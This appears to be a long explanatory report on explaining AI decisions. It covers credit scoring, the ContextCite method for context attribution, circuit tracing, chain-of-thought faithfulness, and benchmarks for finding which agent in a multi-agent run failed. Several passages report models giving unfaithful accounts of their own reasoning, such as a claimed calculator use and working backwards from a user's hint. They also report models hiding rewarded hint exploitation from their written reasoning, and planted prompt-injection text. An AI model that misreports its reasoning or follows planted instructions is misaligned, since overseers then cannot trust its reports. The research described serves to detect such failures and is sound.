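The ranking that the Wiesbaden court ordered has a further problem when features are correlated. Suppose applicants with higher incomes nearly always pay higher rents. Two equally accurate models could then differ, with one relying mainly on income and the other mainly on rent, so giving both models the same ranking would misdescribe one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, generalises this by showing that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete in ranking every pair of features. One solution is to leave income and rent unranked relative to each other.

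A ranking that explains one refusal by one model only has to be accurate for that model, so the order remains workable. But if SCHUFA retrains its model, the main reason for a person's low score may change even if her circumstances don't.

### Scores that applicants can add up

Many of these difficulties disappear if the model is simple enough to need no separate explanation. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use such models, because an explanation of a complex model may not accurately describe how the model works. She also disputed the claim that complex models are generally more accurate on data with meaningful features, which would include most credit files.

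If low income always lowered the score by 10 points and arrears always lowered it by 15, the applicant in the example would score 35. Each factor would take off the same number of points whichever was considered first, and the applicant could check the result herself.

SCHUFA introduced a score of this kind in March 2026. It awards points for twelve criteria (Biallo, 2026), whereas the old system had over 250 possible factors. *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that consumers can see the criteria and calculate the score themselves. The Wiesbaden judges had used SCHUFA's announcement of the new score against the company, because they saw no good reason to keep the old score secret when SCHUFA was promising to publish the next one.

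SCHUFA says in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that only about 25% of its industry-score customers use the new score so far, and it expects about half to use it by the end of 2026. Most banks need their supervisor's approval to switch. In June 2026, the German consumer federation vzbv published *Der neue SCHUFA-Score*, a report on complaints about the transparency of the new scoring. Many people may also never look at their score. Fiedler (2026), in *SCHUFA-Score*, describes a survey in which most Germans had never requested theirs.

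A published table of points also doesn't show why a criterion deserves its points, which the Wiesbaden court wanted SCHUFA to explain. Lenders add their own rules, too. TeamBank combined SCHUFA's score with information on income and debts, so an applicant who can calculate her score exactly may still not know why a bank refused her.

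## Finding the passages a language model relied on

A language model may receive whole documents, such as a contract or a page of search results, and use only a sentence or two of them. Context attribution means finding which parts of that text, called the context, led the model to make a particular statement. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defined the problem and proposed a method that deletes sentences from the context and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes.

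### Deleting sentences at random

The obvious approach, known as leave-one-out, is to delete one sentence at a time. It needs a run of the model for every sentence, and the Wikipedia articles in one of their datasets had 166 sentences on average and up to 872. ContextCite deletes many sentences at once:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Make 32 altered versions of the context. In each version, every sentence has a 50% chance of deletion.
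3. For each version, calculate the probability that the model would give the original statement. The model doesn't write a new answer. The program reads off the probability of each token in the old one and multiplies them together.
4. Convert each probability p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sentences that remain. Each sentence's weight is its attribution score.

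Suppose somebody asks where a painting is now, and the model answers "In the Prado". The context has three sentences:

- A: "The family gave the painting to the Prado in 1890."
- B: "It has never left Madrid."
- C: "It measures two metres by three."

Suppose also that C makes no difference and that the probabilities are as follows:

| Sentences kept | Probability of "In the Prado" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
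| A and B | 90% | 2.2 |
| A only | 50% | 0 |
| B only | 8.3% | −2.4 |
| Neither | 1% | −4.6 |

Let a, b and c be 1 if the sentence remains and 0 if it doesn't. This linear model fits every row:

log-odds = −4.6 + 4.6a + 2.2b + 0c

The scores are therefore 4.6 for A, 2.2 for B and 0 for C. The table also shows why the method uses log-odds. B raises the probability by 7 percentage points when A is absent and by 40 points when A is present, but it adds 2.2 to the log-odds in both cases.

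With three sentences, we could try all eight combinations. With 98 sentences, as in one of the published examples, 32 measurements would normally be too few to determine 98 weights. ContextCite gets round this with LASSO, a fitting procedure that minimises

(sum of squared errors) + λ · (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

The penalty sets the weights of unimportant sentences to exactly zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

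### Checking the scores

To test a ranking, Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the top one, three or five sentences and measure how far the logarithm of the answer's probability falls. In the example, deleting A lowers the probability from 90% to 8.3%, so its logarithm falls by about 2.4. They also calculate the linear datamodeling score, which here compares the predicted and actual effects of deleting random sets of sentences.

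The tests used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, which covered questions about a single article, questions that combine several documents, and news summaries. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, text similarity and average attention weights, which record how much the model draws on each earlier token as it writes, on both models tested. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on the smaller Phi-3-mini.

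To test ContextCite on a known cause, they also planted text in the documents instructing the model to do something the user had not asked for. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90% of cases in one set of documents, 85% in another and 98.9% in a third. The first two sets had only 20 and 22 documents. One apparent miss was correct. Phi-3-mini had refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, a town in New York, and ContextCite traced the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire rather than to the planted text. The model still refused when the researchers removed the planted text.

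### Reducing the number of runs

Attributing an answer with ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as writing it. Most progress since 2024 has been in reducing this computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out by reusing calculations the runs share, scoring paragraphs before sentences, and using a smaller model to discard unpromising text. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are enough to guarantee a good approximation of every leave-one-out score.

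The method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) saves the most computation. A model has hundreds of attention heads, components that each assign their own attention weights, and some heads' weights indicate influence much better than others'. The method learns how much to rely on each head from 2,000 training examples, running the model 32 times on each with random parts deleted. This takes about 64,000 runs, but only once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run, and the scores are about as accurate as those from methods that need 32 or more runs.

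The faster method needs access to the model's internal attention weights. ContextCite needs only the probability the model assigns to a supplied text, so an outsider could use it if the provider reveals those probabilities.

### Citations that the model writes itself

Many assistants put a source number after each sentence. The model generates this number in the same way as the rest of its text, so the number is a claim about the source, not a measurement of the source's influence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) separates two properties of such citations in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system searches for documents and adds them to the prompt. A citation is correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also influenced it. A passage can influence a statement without supporting it, for example when a model misreads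 the passage and makes a false statement. ContextCite can find that passage, but a search for supporting text would miss it.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether a model cites a passage because its wording matches the answer. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer questions from five passages, copied four words of its answer onto the end of a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Citations moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of statements in three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% in a set based on other web text. Three models that developers had trained further by rewarding correct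 answers did no better.

Khan and Bhuyan concede that their result has another explanation. The altered passage contained the words, so the model may have followed the instruction to cite a passage containing its answer. The test also can't show whether the model used the passage it originally cited.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, have the best recent measurement of how often models cite passages they didn't use. They asked six open models 800 questions each. If a value, typically a year, appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, they replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. They counted the model as relying on the passages if it gave the false value, and on what it had learned in training if it repeated the original.

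Among five Qwen2.5 models, the share of answers from memory was 1.2% for the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) and 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). For Llama-3.1-8B it was 15.7%. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters still gave a citation for 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about the same share as for their other answers.

These rates depend on how implausible the false value is. When Abbas and colleagues moved years by 2 to 5, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory 4.6% of the time. The figure rose to 8.2% at their standard distance of 18 to 40 years and to 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. The test shows whether the model relies on the passage or its memory when the two conflict. In ordinary use they usually agree, and the test can't show which one the model relies on then. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest model gave an unanticipated kind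 of response, which included the value in the passage, the value it remembered and a warning that the source looked wrong.

Abbas and colleagues then tried programs that check whether a passage supports a statement. The programs could not identify which answers came from memory. The researchers' explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the altered passages no longer contained the original value. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, comparing the value in the answer with the value in the passage would have exposed all 35 answers from memory. With unaltered passages, even a perfect checker would miss answers from memory, because the passage does support them.

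### When deleting a passage changes nothing

#### Two passages with the same fact

Suppose two documents both say that the painting is in the Prado. The model gives that answer with a probability of 95% when it has either or both documents, and 5% when it has neither. Leave-one-out gives each document a score of about 0, as if neither mattered.

ContextCite does better, because about a quarter of its altered versions omit both documents. But a linear model can't represent an effect that appears only when both are deleted. The best fit gives each document a weight of 2.9, the same as its Shapley value. It correctly predicts that deleting both will lower the log-odds by 5.9, but it also predicts that deleting one will lower them by 2.9, when that changes nothing. Each further copy halves the weights. With ten copies, only one altered version in 1,024 omits them all, so 32 runs would usually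 fail to detect the fact's influence.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest checking the linear model against a few runs left out of the fitting. This can reveal the poor fit when the context has two copies of the fact, but probably not when it has ten, because the extra runs would almost never omit all ten either. Deleting everything that states the fact is safer. In *CUE-R* (2026), removing both of an answer's supporting passages did far more damage than removing either one alone.

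Test sets can hide the problem by leaving out many questions whose answer appears more than once on the page. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a procedure that builds a test set by masking parts of a page and dropping ambiguous cases. The procedure kept 68% of the questions whose answer appeared once, but only 37% of those whose answer was repeated. A method could therefore do well on such a test and still fail on ordinary documents, which often repeat information.

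An investigator can also give the model only one passage. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, call a passage necessary if the model gets the answer wrong without it, and sufficient if the model gets the answer right with only that passage. Each document about the painting is sufficient, so neither is necessary.

#### Facts the model already knew

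In one ContextCite example, a model read an article about the Australian politician Robert Askin and correctly said that he represented the Liberal Party. The highest-scoring sentence got 0.04, meaning that including it raised the odds of the answer by only 4%. The article probably mentions his party many times, and the model may also have known it from training. Either could explain the low scores, and the scores alone can't distinguish between them.

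Trinh and colleagues studied the effect of prior knowledge by fine-tuning models on material that also appeared in their prompts. They compared how passages were ranked before and after fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. For Llama-3-8B, the four methods they tested, including ContextCite, scored between 0.36 and 0.43. They consider this a failure, because the passages still contain the knowledge needed for the answer. But if the model no longer needs a passage, a lower score for that passage correctly reflects what the model used. Low passage scores are therefore hard to interpret, because they can mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model already knew what it says.

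Deleting all the passages helps a little in telling whether an answer came from them or from the model's memory. If the answer remains likely, the model could have produced it from memory, though it may still have used the passages. Abbas and colleagues compared the probability of the disputed value with and without the passages. On average, this comparison ranked an answer from memory above one from the passages 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Deleting one passage at a time gave only 54% to 67%. They consider even the better method too inaccurate to act on, because it measures whether the model could answer without the passages, not whether it used them.

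Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie.

### When an agent acts on a false passage

Reasoning models and agents write text between reading a document and producing a result. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The birth year comes from a document, but ContextCite may find no source for the age, because the model can calculate it from its own previous sentence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tries to solve this by measuring how each token influences later ones and tracing that influence back to the documents. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and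 colleagues, 2026) estimates the influence of each step in a model's written reasoning, using a number of runs that grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides an agent's transcript into the user's request, the agent's thoughts, its tool calls, the results it read and its stored memory. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) points out that the cause may lie many steps before the action. Different parts of an action can also have different causes. One passage may have led the agent to choose a tool, while another supplied the customer number it entered. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) therefore has the auditor specify what to explain before the search begins.

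Suppose an agent reads a web page with a wrong part number, copies the number into its notes and orders the part twenty steps later. If an investigator deletes the page from the transcript and recalculates the probability of the order, the probability barely changes because the number is still in the notes. The page therefore gets a low score, but that doesn't rule it out as the source of the error. To see the page's effect, the investigator has to delete the number everywhere it appears, or rerun the agent without the page from the step where it first read it.

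A high score means that a passage made the action more likely, but a true passage or a legitimate instruction can score just as high as a false or planted one. To tell them apart, the investigator has to check the facts, where the passage came from and who could have edited the page. *LMLineage* (2026) reports that people who operate agents still search raw transcripts by hand when something goes wrong, and proposes recording links between input and output sentences without extra runs of the model. The investigator could use such a record to choose which passages to delete first, but she would still have to rerun the agent to confirm the cause.

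## Following a calculation inside a model

Deleting a passage can show that an answer depended on it, but not how the model got from the passage to the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how a model reaches an answer in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using the sum 36 + 59, which needs no documents and has one right answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024, answers 95 without writing out any working. The researchers traced the calculation through the model, then asked the model how it had got the answer, and it described a different calculation.

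### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that led a model to produce one particular token, with an arrow wherever one step contributed to another. The obvious steps to draw would be the model's neurons, the individual units in its MLP layers. But most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which would make the diagram unreadable. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore use a more readable substitute:

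1. Train a second network to reproduce the output of the MLP layers. For Haiku it has 30 million features, each of which should ideally respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. Training penalises it for using many features at once, and on average 235 are active at each token.
2. Run the model on the prompt and note which features are active. Keep the original model's attention patterns fixed, and add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's. On this prompt, the corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the model.
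3. For each pair of features, multiply the activity of the earlier one by the strength of its connection to the later one. The product is the earlier feature's contribution.
4. Prune the graph, keeping the features with the most influence on the answer, directly or through other features. This typically removes about nine in ten features and a fifth of the explained behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features by hand and group similar ones.
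5. Suppress or excite a group of features in the original model, and check whether the other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

Because step 2 fixes the attention patterns, the contributions to a feature add up. Suppose a feature receives 3 from "the first number ends in 6" and 2.5 from "the second number ends in 9", and becomes active only above 4. Neither input is enough alone, but together they total 5.5 and activate the feature, so it works like the entry for 6 + 9 in an addition table.

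Ameisen and colleagues explain why a model needs such entries. Suppose a single feature tried to detect every pair of digits that adds up to 5. Its total input for the digits x and y would be u(x) + w(y), where u and w are the contributions of the two digits. But

[u(1) + w(4)] + [u(2) + w(3)] = [u(1) + w(3)] + [u(2) + w(4)]

If both totals on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model has to detect particular pairs and combine them in a later step.

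### Two paths to 95

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers of roughly the right size feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 feed a feature for that pair of endings, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The model combines the two results in its last layers to get 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

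To see what each feature responds to, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They had previously judged the features by examples of ordinary text and made many mistakes, such as thinking that a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 represented any sum ending in 5. Labels are probably less reliable for features that represent vaguer ideas, such as refusing a request, because researchers can't test every case.

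The suppression tests mostly agreed with the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for either number's last digit, the last-digit path shut down but the estimate near 92 stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the features for rough size had the opposite effect. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, and Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading much into the exact numbers. The tests are good evidence that there are two separate paths, but weaker evidence about how each one works.

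The feature for the endings 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In a list of academic references, the model predicted that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is right if we count volumes from 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year became 1998. This is convincing support for the label, because the prediction changed as the label implies in a different kind of text.

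### The model's own explanation

When the researchers asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). They made another graph for the 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before.

The explanation is partly right, since the pair 6 and 9 did supply the last digit. But the graph has no carrying step. In longhand addition, the tens digit depends on the sum of the ones, whereas the model's estimate near 92 stayed mostly intact without the features for the ones. The graph is incomplete, so the model may also carry in a way the researchers can't see, but its estimate doesn't seem to depend on carrying.

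Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations in its training text, but learned to add as training adjusted its parameters until the answers were right, without giving it a method to copy.

The explanation describes a valid method that gives the right answer, so somebody who checks it will find nothing wrong, but they could still draw false conclusions from it. For example, they might expect the model to be reliable on sums that need no carrying, such as 31 + 52, though a poor estimate of the answer's size could cause errors there too. If the bank asked agent 2 why it had refused the loan and copied the reply into its letter, the applicant might likewise get a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the score. A correct answer and a plausible explanation are therefore not enough to establish that the explanation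 is faithful, though we can't tell from one sum how often explanations are unfaithful.

### What the graph misses

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

The substitute for Haiku's MLP layers has a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller research model, the best substitute, running without corrections, predicted the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases, which excluded the easiest ones. The corrections make up for these errors, but nobody can interpret them. When the researchers gave Haiku a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malicious software, nearly everything in the graph for that part of the prompt was a correction, so they couldn't trace why the model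 refused.

The graph also doesn't explain attention. Haiku was asked which year the Second World War ended, given three options, and correctly chose option B. The graph traced this answer to features active on the right option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as right.

The graph normally includes only active features, so it can also miss part of the cause of a false answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. If a name activates the familiar-name features but the model has no other information about the person, it may give a made-up answer, partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about a real basketball player, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

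Even when the substitute gives the right output, it may use a different computation from the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the corrected substitute and the original, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. They also ranked pairs of features by the first feature's influence on the second in the graph, and by the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72. The graph is therefore a useful source of hypotheses, but each one still needs testing.

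In 2025, Anthropic estimated that it took a person a few hours to understand a graph, even for a prompt of only tens of words. A loan file could contain thousands of words. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free version of the tracing tools for popular open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Outsiders can use it to study those models, but not Claude.

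### Reading words the model has not written

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that shows less about how steps connect but is easier to use on many prompts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for words that a model is ready to use but may never write. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

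Let h be the model's representation of a token at one layer, or its internal state there. The researchers calculated how a small change in h would change the state in the final layer, both at that token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts, which gives one table, J, for each layer. Then

word scores = W · norm(J · h)

where norm rescales the result and W is the table the model already uses to turn its final state into a score for every token. The words with the highest scores are the ones that the state generally disposes the model to write, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

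They applied it to Claude Opus 4.5 as the model calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. At the last token of the prompt, the first intermediate result, 21, reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the layers. The next, 42, followed a little later, and the answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers. Separate intervention experiments showed that the model used these numbers at the same depths.

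To test causation on more examples, the researchers swapped one word's direction in the model's internal state for another's. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is stronger evidence than a few successful graphs, although the swaps often failed.

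The researchers also built representations of the intermediate concepts without using the J-lens and split each into two parts. The part the J-lens could read accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it alone changed the answer to match 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when they prevented it from affecting the first part.

Other tests showed that a model can use information that these words don't control. Researchers showed a model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal state. The model then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right width even though no character count appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers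 appeared there and controlled the answer.

This suggests how a model could do one thing and report another, because the process that carries out a task can be separate from the information available for a report. That explanation would fit the case of 36 + 59, but the swaps don't settle it because they worked poorly for number words, either because the model calculates with small numbers elsewhere or because the J-lens doesn't represent those numbers well. The J-lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but the success rates above come from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

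### Written reasoning as a record

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike the explanation of 36 + 59, this text can affect the answer because it comes first. Anyone investigating a decision will want to read it, as investigators did after AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. But written reasoning can also be unfaithful.

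Lindsey and colleagues found examples of both kinds in Haiku. When the model calculated the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched the graph, which included the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. In a third case, the model had to find the cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had got 4 by hand. The model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8.

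A simple counterfactual test supports this reading. When the researchers changed the answer the user suggested, the model changed its reasoning about the cosine to reach the new answer, but still calculated the square root correctly. An outsider could run this test without seeing inside the model. But the researchers already suspected what they would find, and an investigator without that suspicion might not know which part of the prompt to change.

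Anthropic tested this kind of omission on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, they concluded that it had used the hint and checked whether its reasoning said so. Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%, averaged over six kinds of hint. The researchers also trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

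These models are now old, and planted hints are an artificial test. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used standard test questions without hints. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model answers yes to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

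More recent work doesn't give a single rate of faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason, but the experiment tested only hints about what the user believed. The paper also describes research on monitorability, which is how well someone can detect what matters about a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. A model can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning leaves out key factors, and monitorability varies sharply between model families. In September 2026, OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

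Which text an investigator has also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the reasoning of open-weight models differs from the answers that follow it. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that the reasoning may be more faithful than the answers, so a bank that stores only its agents' final answers could lose the better record.

The best argument for using written reasoning is that hard problems often force a model to write down intermediate results. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten most active J-lens words at each token, except those the model was about to write. On a set of school mathematics problems, this hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They think the written steps held results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its internal state. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made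 a related argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR repeated the hint test with hints that were difficult to decode, and the models almost always wrote out the decoding steps.

Using a simple hint takes no such work, so a model can easily leave the hint out of its written reasoning. The same could be true of a postcode in a loan file. If the postcode never appears in agent 2's reasoning, that is only weak evidence that it had no effect. If it does appear, the investigator has a specific lead, which she can check by changing the postcode and running the agent again.

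The investigator can also test the agent's written reasoning. Researchers have cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied with the model and the task. If agent 2 writes "monthly income: €1,950" before giving its score, she can change the figure there, leave the file as it is and let the agent continue. If the score changes, the agent used what it had written. If it doesn't, the income may still have mattered, because the agent can read the original figure in the file.

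## Asking a model which agent made the mistake

An investigator usually starts by reading the transcript to find out which of several agents went wrong. The bank's three agents produce a short transcript, but agents that search the web together can take more than a hundred steps before giving a wrong answer. Developers would like to give such a transcript to a language model and ask it which agent made the mistake and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. It contains 184 transcripts of failed runs, each labelled with one agent and one step.

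### Defining the mistake

Let τ be the record of a run in which one agent acts at each step, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Keep all the earlier steps, replace the mistake with a correct action, and let the later steps change accordingly. Call the new run τ′. The mistake is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts. Agent accuracy is the share of transcripts for which a model names the right agent, and step accuracy is the share for which it names exactly the right step.

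This definition describes a counterfactual test, but Zhang and colleagues did not run it to make their labels. People read the transcripts and judged what a correction would have done. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) notes that the methods researchers test on the benchmark also use only the transcript, without running the counterfactual.

The definition is also hard to apply as written. Zhang and colleagues say that the later steps change "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in almost any run decisive, because correcting it also corrects everything after it. The annotators instead followed a guideline to pick the agent that made the most serious mistake, and then a step by that agent. In the refused loan example, the formal definition picks out agent 1's mislabelled figure, but an annotator would name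 agent 3 if they thought its failure to compare the figure with the payslip was more serious.

### How the failures were collected and labelled

The transcripts come from 127 multi-agent systems, but one program, CaptainAgent, generated 126 of them. It assembles a new team of agents for each task, all running on GPT-4o. The other system is Magentic-One, a hand-designed, general-purpose system of five agents, including one that browses the web and one that opens files. The tasks are questions from two existing test sets, GAIA and AssistantBench, and typically require the agents to look things up. Zhang and colleagues kept only failed runs. The 126 from the generated systems have 5 to 10 steps each, and the 58 from Magentic-One have 5 to 130.

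Three specialists in AI agents divided up the transcripts. For each transcript, they named an agent, a step and a reason, and noted whether they were unsure. Each annotator was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The three discussed these cases until they agreed, then checked some of one another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per transcript. If an agent had failed to find something on a website, for example, the annotator had to visit the site to see whether the information was there.

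Since each transcript had only one first reader, these figures don't show how often two people would independently pick the same step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured this for their own similar benchmark. Before any discussion, their annotators' agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. So even experienced people often disagree about the step, which limits what we can conclude from a model's score.

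### Three ways to ask

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of putting the question to GPT-4o:

- All at once: the model reads the whole transcript and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads the first step and says whether it contains an error, then the first two, and so on. The search ends at the first error it reports.
- Binary search: the model says which half of the transcript contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

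The methods differ greatly in cost. If a transcript has n steps of T tokens each, reading it all at once takes nT tokens. Going step by step means rereading the earlier steps every time, so a search that ends at step i takes

T · (1 + 2 + … + i) = T · i(i + 1)/2

Suppose a transcript has 50 steps of length T and the model reports an error at step 20. If the model checks one step at a time, rereading from the start each time, it reads 210T in total, compared with 50T if it reads the whole transcript once. For a transcript of n steps, binary search reads n steps, then n/2, then n/4 and so on, which adds up to less than 2nT.

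The costs in the table were measured on the Magentic-One runs. The accuracies are averages over both types of system, and over tests with and without the correct answer to the original task given to the model.

| Method | Tokens | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17,106 | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 34,659 | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 87,720 | 32.1% | 14.2% |
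| Random choice | none | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best results in 2025 were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2% in identifying the step, but no single method achieved both. The 14.2% is less than three points better than guessing, and reading the transcript all at once was worse than guessing at identifying the step.

Zhang and colleagues think the model needs the whole conversation to compare the agents, but struggles to pinpoint one step in a long text. The results for near misses support this. On the Magentic-One runs, the all-at-once method came within five steps of the labelled step 43% of the time, compared with 34% for the step-by-step method, so it seems to find the right region more often than the right step. They also combined the two methods by choosing the agent from the whole transcript, then searching only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy on these runs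 from 7.9% to 12.3% and used 149,177 tokens per transcript. On the longest transcripts, with 93 steps or more, step accuracy fell close to zero for all three basic methods.

Adding up the answers over many runs worked better. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often made Magentic-One's decisive error. A developer could use this result to decide which agent to improve first. The test is easy, though, because a model that named that agent every time would also pass.

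### Scores in October 2026

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on Who&When, apparently with the step-by-step method.

| Model | Generated systems: agent | Generated systems: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.67% | 50.79% | 82.14% | 35.71% |
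| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.90% | 46.03% | 78.57% | 39.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.14% | 42.86% | 67.86% | 28.57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.08% | 52.38% | 67.86% | 35.71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.90% | 50.79% | 57.14% | 25.00% |

With the same method, GPT-4o had found the right step in 7% to 9% of the Magentic-One runs and 15% to 26% of the generated ones. Models have improved a lot, but the best still name the wrong step in most of the long transcripts.

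The order of the newer models means much less. Zheng and colleagues tested on only part of the benchmark and don't give the number of transcripts, but the percentages fit 63 generated runs and 28 from Magentic-One. If those counts are right, one transcript moves a Magentic-One score by 3.6 points, and Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 at identifying the step by one transcript, 11 to 10. GPT-5.6 Terra's lead on the generated runs would also be one transcript. With 11 right out of 28, the true rate could plausibly be from about 24% to 58%. Zheng and colleagues reached the closed models through the software kit for Cursor, a coding tool, so a developer who calls a model directly may get somewhat different results.

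### What small models encode but don't report

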